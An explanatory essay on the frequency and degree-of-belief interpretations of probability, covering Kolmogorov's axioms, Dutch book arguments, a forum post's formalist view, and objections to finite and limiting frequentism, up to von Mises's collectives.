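# Probability as Relative Frequency and as Degree of Belief, and Whether the First Can Be Derived from the Second

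## What do the frequency reading and the belief reading of probability say?

Probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely something is. Mathematicians largely agree on the rules for calculating with it, but philosophers and statisticians disagree about what it measures. The two most popular answers are the frequency reading and the belief reading. On the frequency reading, held by frequentists, a probability is a relative frequency, which is the number of trials in which an outcome occurs divided by the total number of trials. Some frequentists count trials that actually happened, while others imagine an endless series. On the belief reading, held by Bayesians, a probability is a degree of belief, which is how confident a person who reasons consistently is that a statement is true. Bayesians use Bayes' theorem to revise this degree of belief as evidence comes in.

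Suppose a coin is biased, but nobody knows towards which side or by how much. In his essay *Probability is in the Mind*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, gives the two standard answers for the probability that the first toss lands heads. The frequentist says it is some number other than 1/2, because over many tosses the proportion of heads will not settle at 1/2, whichever side the coin favours. The Bayesian says it is exactly 1/2, because there is as much reason to expect heads as tails, so someone who had to bet would have no ground for preferring either side.

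Yudkowsky sides with the Bayesian. But *(Subjective Bayesianism vs. Frequentism) VS. Formalism*, a post on the same web forum, moves the coin to a bar and concludes that both drinkers are right because they are answering different questions. One question is how often heads would come up if someone tossed the coin forever. The other is how confident a person should be that the first toss will be heads, knowing only that the coin is biased. Once the questions are separated, the drinkers have no fact about the coin to disagree about. They can still disagree about which number should be called "probability" and, the post adds, about which methods statisticians should use.

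A person's degree of belief can differ from the relative frequency even when the person knows the frequency. Yudkowsky imagines an automatic coin-tosser that produces half heads and half tails, and a robot with eyes sharp enough to predict the tosses with 90% accuracy. A bystander who has seen only the record should have a degree of belief of 1/2 that the next toss is heads. A bystander who hears the robot call "heads" should have a degree of belief of about 0.9. Their degrees of belief differ because they know different things, but the relative frequency over the whole run is the same for both, since it depends on which series of trials one counts.

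### The rules

Whichever reading one prefers, the calculations run on the same few rules. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov set them out in a short German book of 1933, which appeared in English as *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950). Write P(A) for the probability of A. For finitely many events the axioms come to this:

1. No probability is negative: P(A) ≥ 0.
2. Something that is bound to happen has probability 1.
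3. If A and B cannot both happen, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The rest of the elementary theory follows from these. It is certain, for example, that either A happens or it does not, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. (For infinite collections of events Kolmogorov added a further axiom, which some Bayesians reject. Nothing below depends on it.)

One definition goes with the axioms. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of A on the supposition that B holds:

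P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than 0.

Multiplying out gives P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B). Since "A and B" is the same event as "B and A", it also equals P(A) × P(B | A), and setting the two products equal yields Bayes' theorem:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

As Alan Hájek points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the axioms give 1 to the certain and 0 to the impossible, but otherwise only determine which further probabilities follow from those one already has. The starting values have to come from an interpretation. An interpretation also has to make the axioms true, a requirement the philosopher Wesley Salmon listed among his tests for any account of probability.

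### Why relative frequencies obey the rules

Suppose there are ten chips, six red and four blue. Five red chips and one blue chip lie on a table, and the other four are in a bag.

| | On the table | In the bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Blue | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

If each chip counts as a trial, the relative frequency of red is 6/10 and that of blue is 4/10. Neither is negative. Every chip is red or blue, so the frequency of "red or blue" is 10/10, or 1. This equals 6/10 + 4/10 because no chip is both.

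Six chips are on the table and five of them are red, so the frequency of red given that a chip is on the table is 5/6. The formula for conditional probability gives the same result. The frequency of "red and on the table" is 5/10, the frequency of "on the table" is 6/10, and 5/10 divided by 6/10 is 5/6. The tens cancel, so dividing by P(B) has the same effect as counting only the chips on the table.

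A conditional probability depends on which event is the condition. One of the six chips on the table is blue, so P(blue | table) = 1/6. One of the four blue chips is on the table, so P(table | blue) = 1/4. Bayes' theorem converts the second into the first: (1/4 × 4/10) / (6/10) = 1/6.

The same argument works for any number of trials. In n trials, let m be the number in which "A or B" occurs, and let m₁ and m₂ be the numbers for A and for B. If A and B never occur together, then m = m₁ + m₂, and dividing by n gives m/n = m₁/n + m₂/n, which is the third axiom. Kolmogorov justified the first five of his axioms from frequencies in this way, under the heading of their "empirical deduction". He said that after many repetitions one can be practically certain that P(A) and the relative frequency of A differ very little, and that it is therefore reasonable to give P the properties that relative frequencies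 have. He did not say that the two are identical. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, traces the passage through Kolmogorov's letters and finds that he first meant to call the whole section the empirical justification of the axioms.

### Why degrees of belief should obey them

Relative frequencies always follow the rules of probability, because counts add up whatever anyone thinks. Psychologists have found that people's degrees of belief often break these rules, so a Bayesian needs a reason why beliefs ought to follow them.

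In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey put the frequency theory aside for the time being to work out a logic of partial belief. He proposed to measure a belief by the bets a person would take, as did the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. For a ticket that pays 1.00 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it does not, a person's degree of belief in rain is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket.

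Suppose someone has a degree of belief of 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. That person will consider 0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1.00 if it rains, and also for one that pays 1.00 if it doesn't. Buying both costs 1.20, but exactly one will pay, so the person loses 0.20 whatever the weather. (William Talbott, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on Dutch book arguments, gives a similar example with beliefs of 0.51 and 0.51 and a loss of two cents.) Someone with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.4 will sell both tickets for 0.80 and then have to pay out 1.00. To avoid a sure loss, the two degrees of belief must add up to 1, as the second and third axioms require.

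A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses in every case. Susan Vineberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, constructs one against anyone whose degrees of belief violate a given axiom of probability, taking each axiom in turn. For instance, someone whose degree of belief in a certainty is below 1 will sell, for less than 1.00, a ticket on which they are sure to owe 1.00. De Finetti called degrees of belief "coherent" if they allow no Dutch book. The argument would be weak if people who obeyed the axioms were also open to Dutch books, but in 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved that they are not, as long as the number of bets is finite.

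The rain tickets show why. Suppose someone with beliefs of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain buys *a* tickets on rain and *b* tickets on no rain, where a negative number means selling. They gain 0.4 × (*a* − *b*) if it rains and 0.6 × (*b* − *a*) if it stays dry. Whenever one of these is negative the other is positive, so no choice of *a* and *b* loses money in both cases.

Betting also explains the formula for conditional probability. A bet that tomorrow's train will be late if it snows can be made with a ticket that costs *q*, pays 1.00 if it snows and the train is late, pays nothing if it snows and the train is on time, and refunds *q* if it does not snow. A buyer could get the same payments from one ticket that pays 1.00 for "snow and late" plus a fraction *q* of a ticket that pays 1.00 for "no snow". Two packages with the same payments should have the same price, so *q* = P(snow and late)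 + *q* × (1 − P(snow)). Solving for *q* gives P(snow and late) / P(snow), which is P(late | snow). Bayesians add the rule that a person who becomes certain that it has snowed, and learns nothing else, should then believe to degree *q* that the train will be late.

The argument can't rest only on the fear of losing money, because a person can refuse to bet and, as Vineberg notes, the same faulty prices would guarantee a gain if the bookmaker took the opposite side of every ticket. The fault is better described as putting two prices on one thing. The pair of tickets is worth exactly 1.00 whatever the weather, but someone who assigns 0.6 to both rain and no rain values it at 1.20. Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded this as a kind of inconsistency, and on that view the fault remains even if no one ever places a bet. The argument fits ordinary events such as rain much better than unsettled questions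 of logic. Someone may reasonably be only half sure of a logical truth that is too complicated to check, yet the rules require full belief in it.

Two other arguments support the same rules without any betting. Cox's theorem derives them from consistency requirements on any numerical scale of plausibility. Wikipedia's *Probability axioms* (2001) lists it alongside Dutch books as a usual Bayesian justification for the axioms. Accuracy arguments, such as the one James Joyce published in 1998, show that for any degrees of belief that break the rules, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth whatever happens. For example, believing to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it won't gives a total squared error of 0.52 whether or not it rains, while believing each to degree 0.5 gives 0.50.

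### Three questions to keep apart

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked through the biased coin example in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), long before the barroom version. He supposed a bias of 1/20 towards an unknown side, so the probability of heads is either 11/20 or 9/20. With no reason to favour one over the other, Laplace weighted them equally, which makes the probability of heads on the first toss 1/2, as the Bayesian says. The same averaging gives two heads in a row a probability of 101/400 (half of 121/400 plus half of 81/400), slightly more than the 1/4 for a fair coin. By the formula for conditional probability, the probability of heads on the second toss given heads on the first is 101/400 divided by 1/2, or 0.505. This is slightly above 1/2 because the first head is weak evidence that the coin favours heads.

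The sum contains two kinds of number. The 11/20 and the 9/20 describe the coin, and a frequentist could read them as the long-run frequencies of its two sides. The halves describe Laplace's ignorance about which side the coin favours. He multiplied the two kinds together without hesitation, and the answer makes sense. Whether he was justified in doing so depends on three questions that are easy to confuse.

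The examples of the chips and the rain tickets suggest that the two readings follow the same mathematical rules, at least for finitely many events. It takes more argument to decide whether this makes probability one abstract structure with two interpretations or two different things that happen to follow the same rules.

Frequencies and degrees of belief obey the same axioms, but that does not settle whether one reading can be derived from the other. The lengths of a stick's parts also obey the axioms if the whole stick counts as 1, and nobody expects to derive lengths from beliefs, or the reverse. A derivation would have to start from degrees of belief alone and arrive at what frequentists say about frequencies, or go in the opposite direction.

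A frequency derived from a person's beliefs need not match the facts. Someone who is 0.9 confident of heads on every toss of a coin will expect about nine heads in every ten tosses. The coin may still land heads half the time, even if the person's beliefs before the first toss were coherent.

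## Can probability be one abstract calculus with two interpretations?

Some philosophers and statisticians think that frequentists and Bayesians don't really disagree about what probability is. They see probability as a piece of mathematics, like arithmetic, that fits both relative frequency and rational degree of belief, among other things. *(Subjective Bayesianism vs. Frequentism) VS. Formalism*, the forum post about the two drinkers and the biased coin, contains a simple argument for this view. Its writer calls the view formalism, and "the formalist" below means that writer.

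### The formalist argument

The argument has five steps.

1. A mathematical theory consists of strings of symbols and rules for turning some strings into others. The strings that the rules produce are its theorems. Until someone gives the symbols a meaning, the theorems are not about anything.
2. If someone gives the symbols a meaning and every theorem then comes out true of some thing, the theory *models* that thing.
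3. If P(A) means the relative frequency of A, the theorems of probability come out true, as the ten chips illustrate.
4. If P(A) means the degree to which a rational person believes A, they come out true again.
5. One theory can model two different things, but one thing cannot be identical with two different things.

Frequencies are not beliefs, so "probability is frequency" and "probability is degree of belief" cannot both be true. But the probability calculus can model both frequency and rational belief. The formalist therefore proposes replacing "is" with "models" in such claims, and expects this to end the dispute.

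The second step has some content, because some interpretations would make theorems false, such as the formalist's example of reading the symbols as being about Boston's night life. For the fifth step, a commenter offers the comparison of a formula that gives both the distance an object falls and the energy of a moving one. For example, 4.9x² is both the distance in metres that a stone falls in x seconds and the energy in joules of a 9.8-kilogram object moving at x metres per second, and nobody argues over which of these the formula really is.

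The formalist also has a weaker objection to saying that probability "is" frequency. We can check that density times volume equals mass by measuring all three, but it is unclear what we would measure to check that probability equals frequency. A frequentist can answer that the statement is a definition, and we don't test definitions by measurement.

The fourth step needs the most defence, because the rules deal poorly with unsettled questions of logic and mathematics. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1950) considers the statement that the millionth digit of π is a 7. Nobody had calculated that far in 1950, and a sensible person would have bet on the statement as if its probability were about 1/10, but the usual rules allow only 1 or 0. Good suggested weakening one of his axioms, so that two equivalent statements must have the same probability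 only once a person has seen that they are equivalent. Without a change like this, the calculus models the beliefs of someone who already knows all of mathematics, which is not what most people mean by a rational person.

### Threads, forces and flying bombs

The comparison with other branches of mathematics goes back to Kolmogorov, who wrote that probability should be developed from axioms "in exactly the same way as Geometry and Algebra" (quoted in MacTutor's *Quotations*). His axioms gave the subject the rigour of those branches, but *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) recounts how the debate between objective and subjective views of probability continued.

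In *What is probability?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman uses the comparison with geometry to explain why neither side should be expected to win the debate. A taut thread is a good example of a straight line, but nobody would define a line as a taut thread. Gelman regards betting and long-run frequency as examples of probability in the same way, and he objects to books that present one of them as its only correct foundation. He also thinks none of these examples fits perfectly. For instance, long-run frequencies drift as conditions change, and the price at which someone will bet depends on what they know about the person offering the bet.

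This is looser than the formalist's idea of a model, which requires every theorem to be true. Gelman can accept the digit of π as another imperfect fit, like the sag in the thread. But he then needs a standard for how much misfit is acceptable, and the axioms do not contain one.

In *Probability theory and its models*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) compares Kolmogorov's axioms to Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. Nobody can calculate anything from Newton's law without putting in a particular force, and nobody can get a useful number out of the axioms without first choosing a particular set of probabilities. People choose these by building a model of the coin, the atom or the stock market. Sometimes a scientific theory supports the model, but sometimes the only support is that the numbers fit. For example, the flying bombs that hit London in the Second World War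 fell in a pattern close to the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of scattered events, although nobody had an aerodynamic or military theory of why they should.

Humphreys concludes that the axioms are pure mathematics and have no factual content. Wolfgang Schwarz (2017), in *No interpretation of probability*, goes further and argues that the probabilities in scientific theories can also be left uninterpreted. He suggests that such theories aim to capture noisy relationships in the world, and that they can do this without specifying what kind of thing their probabilities are. But someone who wants to bet on what a theory predicts still has to turn its probabilities into expectations.

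### Two concepts, or two kinds of statement

In 1945 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap also thought the quarrel futile, but for a different reason. He held that the two sides had different concepts and that science needed both. He called the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis probability₁, and relative frequency in the long run probability₂. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* gives the frequency of lung cancer among German men under thirty as an example of probability₂, which has to be found by counting. A statement of probability₁ depends instead on the rules of the language used to state the evidence and the hypothesis, so two people with different rules can give different values without either having miscounted.

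The formalist says only that frequency and belief share a calculus. Carnap goes further by giving the two concepts different names and saying how people find out the value of each, so a reader who meets the number 0.3 can ask which kind of probability it is. In his later work, though, he concentrated entirely on probability₁.

The statistician M. S. Bartlett argued for two theories of probability, one for degrees of belief and one for objective probabilities, to keep them apart. I. J. Good replied that one theory covering both would be more economical, and he attributed the appearance of two kinds of probability to two kinds of statement.

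He imagines that England has N adult men, an unknown number M of whom are over six feet tall, and that someone is about to pick one of the N at random. Let U be the statement that M has some particular value, say a quarter of N. Anyone reasonable who supposes U to be true will believe to degree 1/4 that the man picked will be over six feet. This looks objective because everyone agrees on it, whereas people with different experience of Englishmen will differ in how strongly they believe U itself. But the 1/4 and the strength of belief in U are both degrees of belief. The same treatment works for Laplace's biased coin. Someone who supposes that the coin favours heads believes to degree 11/20 that it will land heads, and Laplace believes to degree 1/2 that the coin does favour heads.

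Good's method has difficulty with scientific theories that contain probabilities of their own. He did not think a sentence about probabilities could itself have a probability, so he looked for an ordinary factual statement to replace it. In genetics, for example, he replaced the theory that an offspring has a certain probability of inheriting a trait with the statement that living things have genes on chromosomes that come in matching pairs. Someone who believes this statement will see the symmetry between the two members of a pair and work out the probability on their own.

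Good knew of no such replacement for quantum theory, so he let U stand for "quantum theory is true" and left it incompletely defined. He called this not very satisfactory but good enough in practice. All that matters about U is that every reasonable person who supposes it true gives the same probabilities to the results of experiments. That is very close to what other philosophers mean by objective chance, and someone who believes in chances could fairly say that Good has hidden them inside U instead of doing without them.

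### Area, mass and Salmon's criteria

If fitting the axioms is enough, many things are interpretations of probability. For example, P(A) could be the area of region A on a board with an area of one square metre. No area is negative, the whole board has area 1, and the areas of regions that do not overlap add up. The formula for conditional probability gives the fraction of region B that A covers. Mass also fits the axioms if the total mass is 1.

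Wesley Salmon's requirement that an interpretation make the axioms true, which he called admissibility, was only the first of his three tests. Alan Hájek quotes the other two as well in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

- **Ascertainability.** There is some method, at least in principle, of finding out what the probabilities are.
- **Applicability.** The probabilities can serve as a "guide of life", in Bishop Butler's phrase.

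Area is admissible, and it is ascertainable because anyone with a ruler can measure it, but it is not applicable. Knowing that a red patch covers three-tenths of a board gives nobody a reason to expect anything. It does if someone is throwing darts at the board without aiming, but then the expectation comes from the way they throw. Hájek divides applicability into several parts because Salmon's phrase is vague. An interpretation should allow probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, which rules out assigning 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one. It should also make clear how probabilities bear on frequencies, rational belief, decisions and science.

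The formalist accepts area and volume as interpretations too, and asks why nobody argues that probability *is* volume. The post's answer is that frequentists and Bayesians are really arguing about statistical methods, and that volume suggests no way of handling uncertainty. This comes close to conceding Salmon's point. The five steps treat frequency, belief and volume exactly alike, so what makes frequency and belief interpretations of *probability* must be what people use them for.

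It also explains why the dispute has lasted. The formula 4.9x² can describe both a falling stone and a moving object without conflict, because nobody needs to choose a single use for it. Frequency and belief compete because each is proposed as a guide to what people should expect.

### Where limiting frequencies break the rules

The third step looked easy with ten chips, but many frequentists take probability to be a limiting relative frequency, the value that the relative frequency approaches as a series of trials goes on without end. Limiting frequencies can violate countable additivity, the further axiom that Kolmogorov added for infinite collections of events. It requires that if infinitely many events can be put in a list, and no two of them can happen together, then the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities.

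In an endless series of trials where the first gives the number 1, the second gives 2, and so on, each positive whole number comes up exactly once. Once 7 has come up, its relative frequency after n trials is 1/n, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows. The same is true of every other number, so all the limiting frequencies are 0 and so is their sum. But every trial gives some positive whole number, so the limiting frequency of getting one is 1. Countable additivity requires this frequency to equal the sum, so limiting relative frequencies can violate it.

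This objection is weaker than it seems. Humphreys quotes Kolmogorov's admission that he restricted himself "arbitrarily" to cases that satisfy the axiom, and degrees of belief can violate it too. Suppose a whole number will be picked, and someone has no more reason to expect one number than any other. Their degree of belief in each number must be 0, because any positive amount would add up to more than 1 over enough numbers, yet their degree of belief that some number will be picked is 1. De Finetti considered such a person coherent and rejected the axiom. A bookmaker would need infinitely many bets to exploit them.

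Limiting frequencies also cause trouble for a formalist who keeps only the rules for finitely many events. Those rules require "A and B" to have a probability whenever A and B do, but A and B can each have a limiting frequency when "A and B" has none. Suppose an endless series of trials is grouped into pairs, and A happens on the first trial of every pair and never on the second. B also happens once in every pair, but on the first trial during some stretches and on the second during others. A and B then each have a limiting frequency of 1/2. The two kinds of stretch alternate, and each stretch is ten times as long as everything before it. A and B always coincide during the first kind and never during the second, so the relative frequency of "A and B" rises above 0.45 by the end of each stretch of the first kind, falls below 0.05 by the end of each stretch of the second, and never settles.

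Frequentists can exclude such series by requiring that a limit exist for every event they want to discuss. This is reasonable, but the existence of the limits is then an assumption about the series and no longer follows from counting. The formalist can instead claim only that the calculus models finite frequencies. That claim is safe, but it preserves the third step only by leaving out the frequencies that many frequentists care about. As Hájek notes, a fair coin tossed a million and one times cannot land heads exactly half the time, so a frequentist who wants the probability of heads to be 1/2 needs something other than the frequency in those tosses.

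### Does the word need something to stand for?

A commenter on the formalist's post objects that if probability is only a calculus, the word no longer refers to anything. Someone who uses Bayes' theorem to calculate a posterior probability (a degree of belief after taking in the evidence) then can't say what they have calculated. The commenter proposes using "probability" only for degrees of belief, because frequencies already have a name and most people first learn the word from examples of likely and unlikely things, so "probably" makes them think of how confident to be.

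The worry about the missing referent is easy to answer, because a person who applies Bayes' theorem to their beliefs can say that the result is a degree of belief. It is harder to decide whether to reserve the word "probability" for degrees of belief. Another commenter points out that the beliefs, the frequencies and the mathematics all need names, and a third proposes "normed measure theory" for the mathematics. The formalist answers that a frequentist could equally claim "probability" for frequencies.

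The Bayesian proposal has some practical merit, because it would stop people from defining probability as frequency and then unknowingly using the word for confidence. But it does not fit all scientific usage. When physicists say that a radium atom has a probability of about 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years, they do not mean to describe anyone's confidence. They can't mean the frequency for that one atom either, since it will decay at most once.

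### What the shared calculus leaves out

Someone draws a chip without looking from a bag that they know contains the ten chips, six red and four blue. Nearly everyone would say that this person should believe to degree 0.6 that the chip will be red. If they instead believe to degree 0.2 that it will be red and to degree 0.8 that it will be blue, their degrees of belief still add up to 1, and no Dutch book can be made against them. The frequencies 0.6 and 0.4 also obey the rules of the calculus, but nothing in the calculus connects them to the person's degrees of belief, so it provides no reason to call the person unreasonable.

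The comparison with 4.9x² fails here. Someone who learns that six chips in ten are red has learned something about how confident to be that a given chip is red, but nobody thinks they can learn the energy of one object from how far another has fallen.

The formalist mentions the usual Bayesian account, in which a frequency is a fact about the world and a person must revise their beliefs in light of every fact they learn. This is true, but it does not establish that the person's degree of belief should match the frequency. Bayes' theorem will bring them to 0.6 only if they already believed to degree 0.6 that the chip would be red on the supposition that six in ten were. If their degree of belief on that supposition was 0.2, learning the proportion leaves them at 0.2. Good's treatment of the Englishmen includes the missing assumption, that in any reasonable set of beliefs the degree of belief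 given U matches the proportion stated in U. He has to add this as a judgment because it does not follow from the axioms.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

The formalist compares the drinkers to two people arguing over whether a falling tree makes a sound with nobody there to hear it. One means vibrations in the air and the other means an experience in somebody's brain, and once they notice this they have nothing left to argue about. This seems right for the biased coin. Good made a similar point about people who refuse to speak of the probability of events that cannot be repeated. He called this "a question of the use of language", and added that such people presumably do feel more or less confident about those events.

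Frequentists and Bayesians who agree about the word "probability" may still do different calculations. The clearest case is their disagreement over whether a fixed hypothesis can have a probability. Bayesians say it can, because people are more or less confident of hypotheses. Frequentists say it cannot, because a hypothesis such as "this drug has no effect" is either true or false, and there is no series of trials in which it is true a certain fraction of the time.

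In the comments on Gelman's post, a self-described frequentist accepts that both kinds of probability typically satisfy the axioms, but denies that anyone can condition on a hypothesis. The definition of P(A | B) divides by P(B), so P(data | hypothesis) makes sense only if the hypothesis has a probability. Gelman replies that people who hold this view write p(y; H), with a semicolon, for the probability of data y under hypothesis H. He is content to write p(y | H) even when he has given H no probability, because he treats conditional probability as basic and derives other probabilities from it.

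An example of Good's shows what difference it makes. A man guesses the results of coin tosses, and the question is whether he has extrasensory perception. Good supposes that each guess will be right with probability 1/2 if the man lacks it and 3/4 if he has it, and he lets the prior (the degree of belief before any tosses) lie anywhere between 10⁻²⁰ and 1/1000. Suppose the man gets nine of ten guesses right.

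The frequentist calculates how often someone without the power would do at least this well. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong guesses, ten have exactly nine right and one has all ten right, so the answer is 11/1024, or about 0.011. By a common convention, a figure below 0.05 is grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that the man is guessing. The figure is not the probability of that hypothesis, which has no probability on the frequency reading.

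The Bayesian does calculate a probability that the man has the power. Getting nine out of ten right has a probability of about 0.188 if he has it and about 0.0098 if he lacks it, a ratio of about 19. Starting from Good's most generous prior of 1/1000, Bayes' theorem gives a degree of belief of about 0.019. A prior of 1/2 would give about 0.95.

Both calculations follow the same axioms, and the formalist can say that each is correct about its own subject. But someone deciding whether to pay for more experiments wants to know how likely the man is to have the power, and only the Bayesian has a number for that. For this reason the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom one of the formalist's commenters cites, complained that frequentist methods answer the wrong question. Frequentists can reply that their 0.011 is the same for everyone, while the Bayesian answer ranged from 0.019 to 0.95 on the same ten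 guesses.

Another commenter treats the interpretation of probability and the choice of statistical methods as separate issues. This commenter thinks the belief interpretation is obviously correct but still recommends frequentist techniques to anyone who cannot find a prior they trust.

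## What does the frequentist mean by probability, and why are repeatable trials needed?

On the frequency interpretation, a probability is the proportion of trials in a series that have a given outcome, so without a series there is no probability. Frequentists disagree about whether the series is actual or endless, and some who choose an endless series also require that nobody could predict later results from earlier ones. This choice affects what a frequentist can say about a single event.

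### Counting what happened

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the Cambridge logician John Venn founded probability on what he called series, large collections of cases that vary irregularly one by one but show a steady proportion when taken together. He thought logic should be a study of "laws of things and not of the laws of our own minds". Discussing the proportions of boys and girls among births, he concluded that probability is "nothing but that proportion".

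Philosophers now call this view finite frequentism. As Alan Hájek defines it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probability of an attribute in a finite reference class (the group of cases being counted) is the relative frequency with which the attribute actually occurs in that class. Each member of the class is a trial. If a town records 1,000 births in a year and 512 of the babies are boys, the probability of a boy in that class is 0.512.

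*Finite Frequency Theories of Probability* (2013), a set of lecture slides, warns that people who discuss "the" finite theory often switch between several versions of it. One version identifies probability with a *measured* proportion. If the registrar overlooked ten girls, the probability of a boy on that version is 0.512 until someone corrects the register and about 0.507 afterwards. It seems better to define probability as the actual proportion among all the births, whether or not anyone has counted them correctly.

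Hájek published fifteen arguments against finite frequentism in 1997. The best known concerns single events. Suppose somebody tosses a new coin once, gets heads, and melts it down. The relative frequency of heads is 1/1, so a finite frequentist must say the probability of heads was 1. If the coin had landed tails, the probability of heads would have been 0. If nobody had tossed it, it would have had no probability of heads at all, even though a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter.

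More tosses reduce this problem but don't remove it. Three tosses can give frequencies of only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a coin tossed exactly three times, or any odd number of times, cannot be fair. In general, n trials can give only multiples of 1/n. Pruss (2012) points out in *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments* that finite frequencies therefore conflict with physics. They are always ratios of whole numbers, whereas quantum theory also uses irrational probabilities. For example, a photon polarised at 22.5 degrees to a filter has a probability of (2 + √2)/4, or about 0.854, of getting through, and the frequency in a finite number of photons can never exactly equal that.

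The probability can also depend on what counts as a trial. If somebody tosses a coin a thousand times and gets 500 heads, the probability of heads is 1/2. But we can also treat all thousand tosses as a single trial. That trial has happened once, so the exact sequence of heads and tails it produced gets probability 1, although nobody would have expected that sequence beforehand.

Hájek also objects that some relative frequencies are not probabilities. He considers the class made up of himself, the Eiffel Tower, the southernmost sandcastle on Santa Monica Beach and Mount Everest. Two of the four are less than seven feet tall, so the relative frequency is 1/2. It would be odd to call this his probability of being under seven feet tall, but finite frequentism provides no way to distinguish such a tally from a probability.

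All these objections come from identifying probability with the recorded frequency. A fair coin can land heads in nine of ten tosses, and most people would say that this record is misleading about the coin's probability of heads. The finite frequentist cannot say so, because on that view the probability of heads in those tosses was 0.9.

### Continuing the series without end

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach identified probability with the limiting relative frequency in an infinite series, as Venn had also done in places. The limit is p if, for any margin, however small, the relative frequency eventually stays within that margin of p. This solves the problems with odd numbers of trials and with quantum theory, because the frequency can approach 1/2 or 0.854... without having to equal it.

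Nobody has tossed a coin infinitely often, though, so the definition usually becomes hypothetical. The probability of heads is then the limit that the relative frequency *would* have if the tosses went on forever. Hájek calls this hypothetical frequentism. Most of the trials are now imaginary, and a single toss matters only as a member of the series. Wesley Salmon, who sympathised with Reichenbach's approach, wrote in 1967 that on the official definition probability has meaning only for infinite sequences of events, not for single events. Spanos (2013) quotes this in *A frequentist interpretation of probability for model-based inductive inference* to dispute it.

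Hájek published another fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism in 2009. Pruss judges all but one of them strong against the standard version of the view, and the exception relies on infinitely small probabilities. Several of the arguments concern what would happen if a trial were repeated forever. The coin in Hájek's pocket has been tossed once. To be tossed forever, it must never wear out and there must always be someone willing to toss it, which might require different laws of nature. Even then, there may be no fact about which results it would produce.

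For some series a limit is doubtful even as an idealisation. Venn observed that series "ultimately fluctuate", especially in human affairs, while in games of chance the drift is too small to notice. The death rate among forty-year-old men has changed greatly since he wrote. If births and deaths went on forever, the rate might never settle, or might settle at a value that reflects conditions a million years from now rather than the risk to anyone alive today.

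#### Changing the order

A limiting frequency also depends on the order of the trials. In the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, half the numbers are even, and the relative frequency of even numbers approaches 1/2. Hájek rearranges the same numbers like this:

1, 3, 5, **2**, 7, 9, 11, **4**, 13, 15, 17, **6**, ...

Now one of the first four numbers is even, two of the first eight are, and k of the first 4k are, so the limiting frequency of even numbers is 1/4. The sequence still contains every number. The even numbers take every fourth place, with 2 in the fourth and 4 in the eighth, and the odd numbers fill the other places without ever running out.

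Reordering an infinite series of coin tosses can also change the limiting frequency of heads. If the limit is 1/2 in the original order, rearranging the tosses so that three tails come before each head gives a limit of 1/4, and other patterns can give any value from 0 to 1. Reordering a finite series cannot change the frequency, because the number of heads stays the same.

A hypothetical frequentist will want to insist on the order in which the tosses happened. Hájek replies that there may be more than one natural order. He imagines someone tossing a coin on a train that moves back and forth along a west-east track. The order of the tosses in time may then differ greatly from their order from west to east, and he sees no reason to prefer either.

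This objection seems weaker for ordinary coins than for the numbers. To put the heads in every fourth place, we have to look at each result before deciding where it goes. The position of a train is unrelated to how a coin lands, so we would expect the limit to be the same in both orders. But the frequentist cannot yet justify this expectation, because the definition of a limit does not require the order to be unrelated to the results.

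#### A record that leaves the limit open

Suppose a coin lands heads on its first 1,000 tosses and then alternates between tails and heads forever. For even n of at least 1,000, the relative frequency of heads after n tosses is 1/2 + 500/n. It is 1 after 1,000 tosses, 0.55 after 10,000 and 0.5005 after a million, and its limit is 1/2. If the coin had landed heads forever, the first 1,000 tosses would have been the same, but the limit would have been 1.

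The same is true after a billion tosses, since any finite beginning is compatible with any limit. Hájek concludes that limiting frequencies fail Salmon's test of ascertainability. Finite frequentists can simply count. Hypothetical frequentists avoid the consequences of tying probability to the actual record, but they can no longer use that record to measure it.

An infinite series doesn't completely separate probability from luck either. Most people would say that a fair coin could land heads forever, although this is extraordinarily unlikely. The hypothetical frequentist has to call a coin that would do so unfair, just as the finite frequentist calls a coin unfair if it lands heads on its only toss.

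### Von Mises's collectives

Richard von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, an address to American statisticians in 1940, defended a stricter theory that he had been developing since 1919. He regarded probability as the study of "mass phenomena and repetitive events", such as games of chance or the attributes of a large population. Its basic notion is the collective (*Kollektiv* in German), an infinite series of results that satisfies two axioms:

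- **Convergence.** The relative frequency of each result has a limit.
- **Randomness.** The limit stays the same in any infinite subseries that one obtains by a place selection.

A place selection is a rule for keeping some results and discarding the others. Whether it keeps the nth result may depend on n and the earlier results, but not on the nth result or any later one. It is like a gambler's system for deciding when to bet. The second axiom then means that no such system can improve the gambler's chances.

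The alternating series 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... satisfies the axiom of convergence because the frequency of 1 tends to 1/2. But a gambler who bets on 1 only after seeing a 0 will win every time. This rule is a place selection, and it raises the frequency of 1 from 1/2 to 1, so the series is not a collective.

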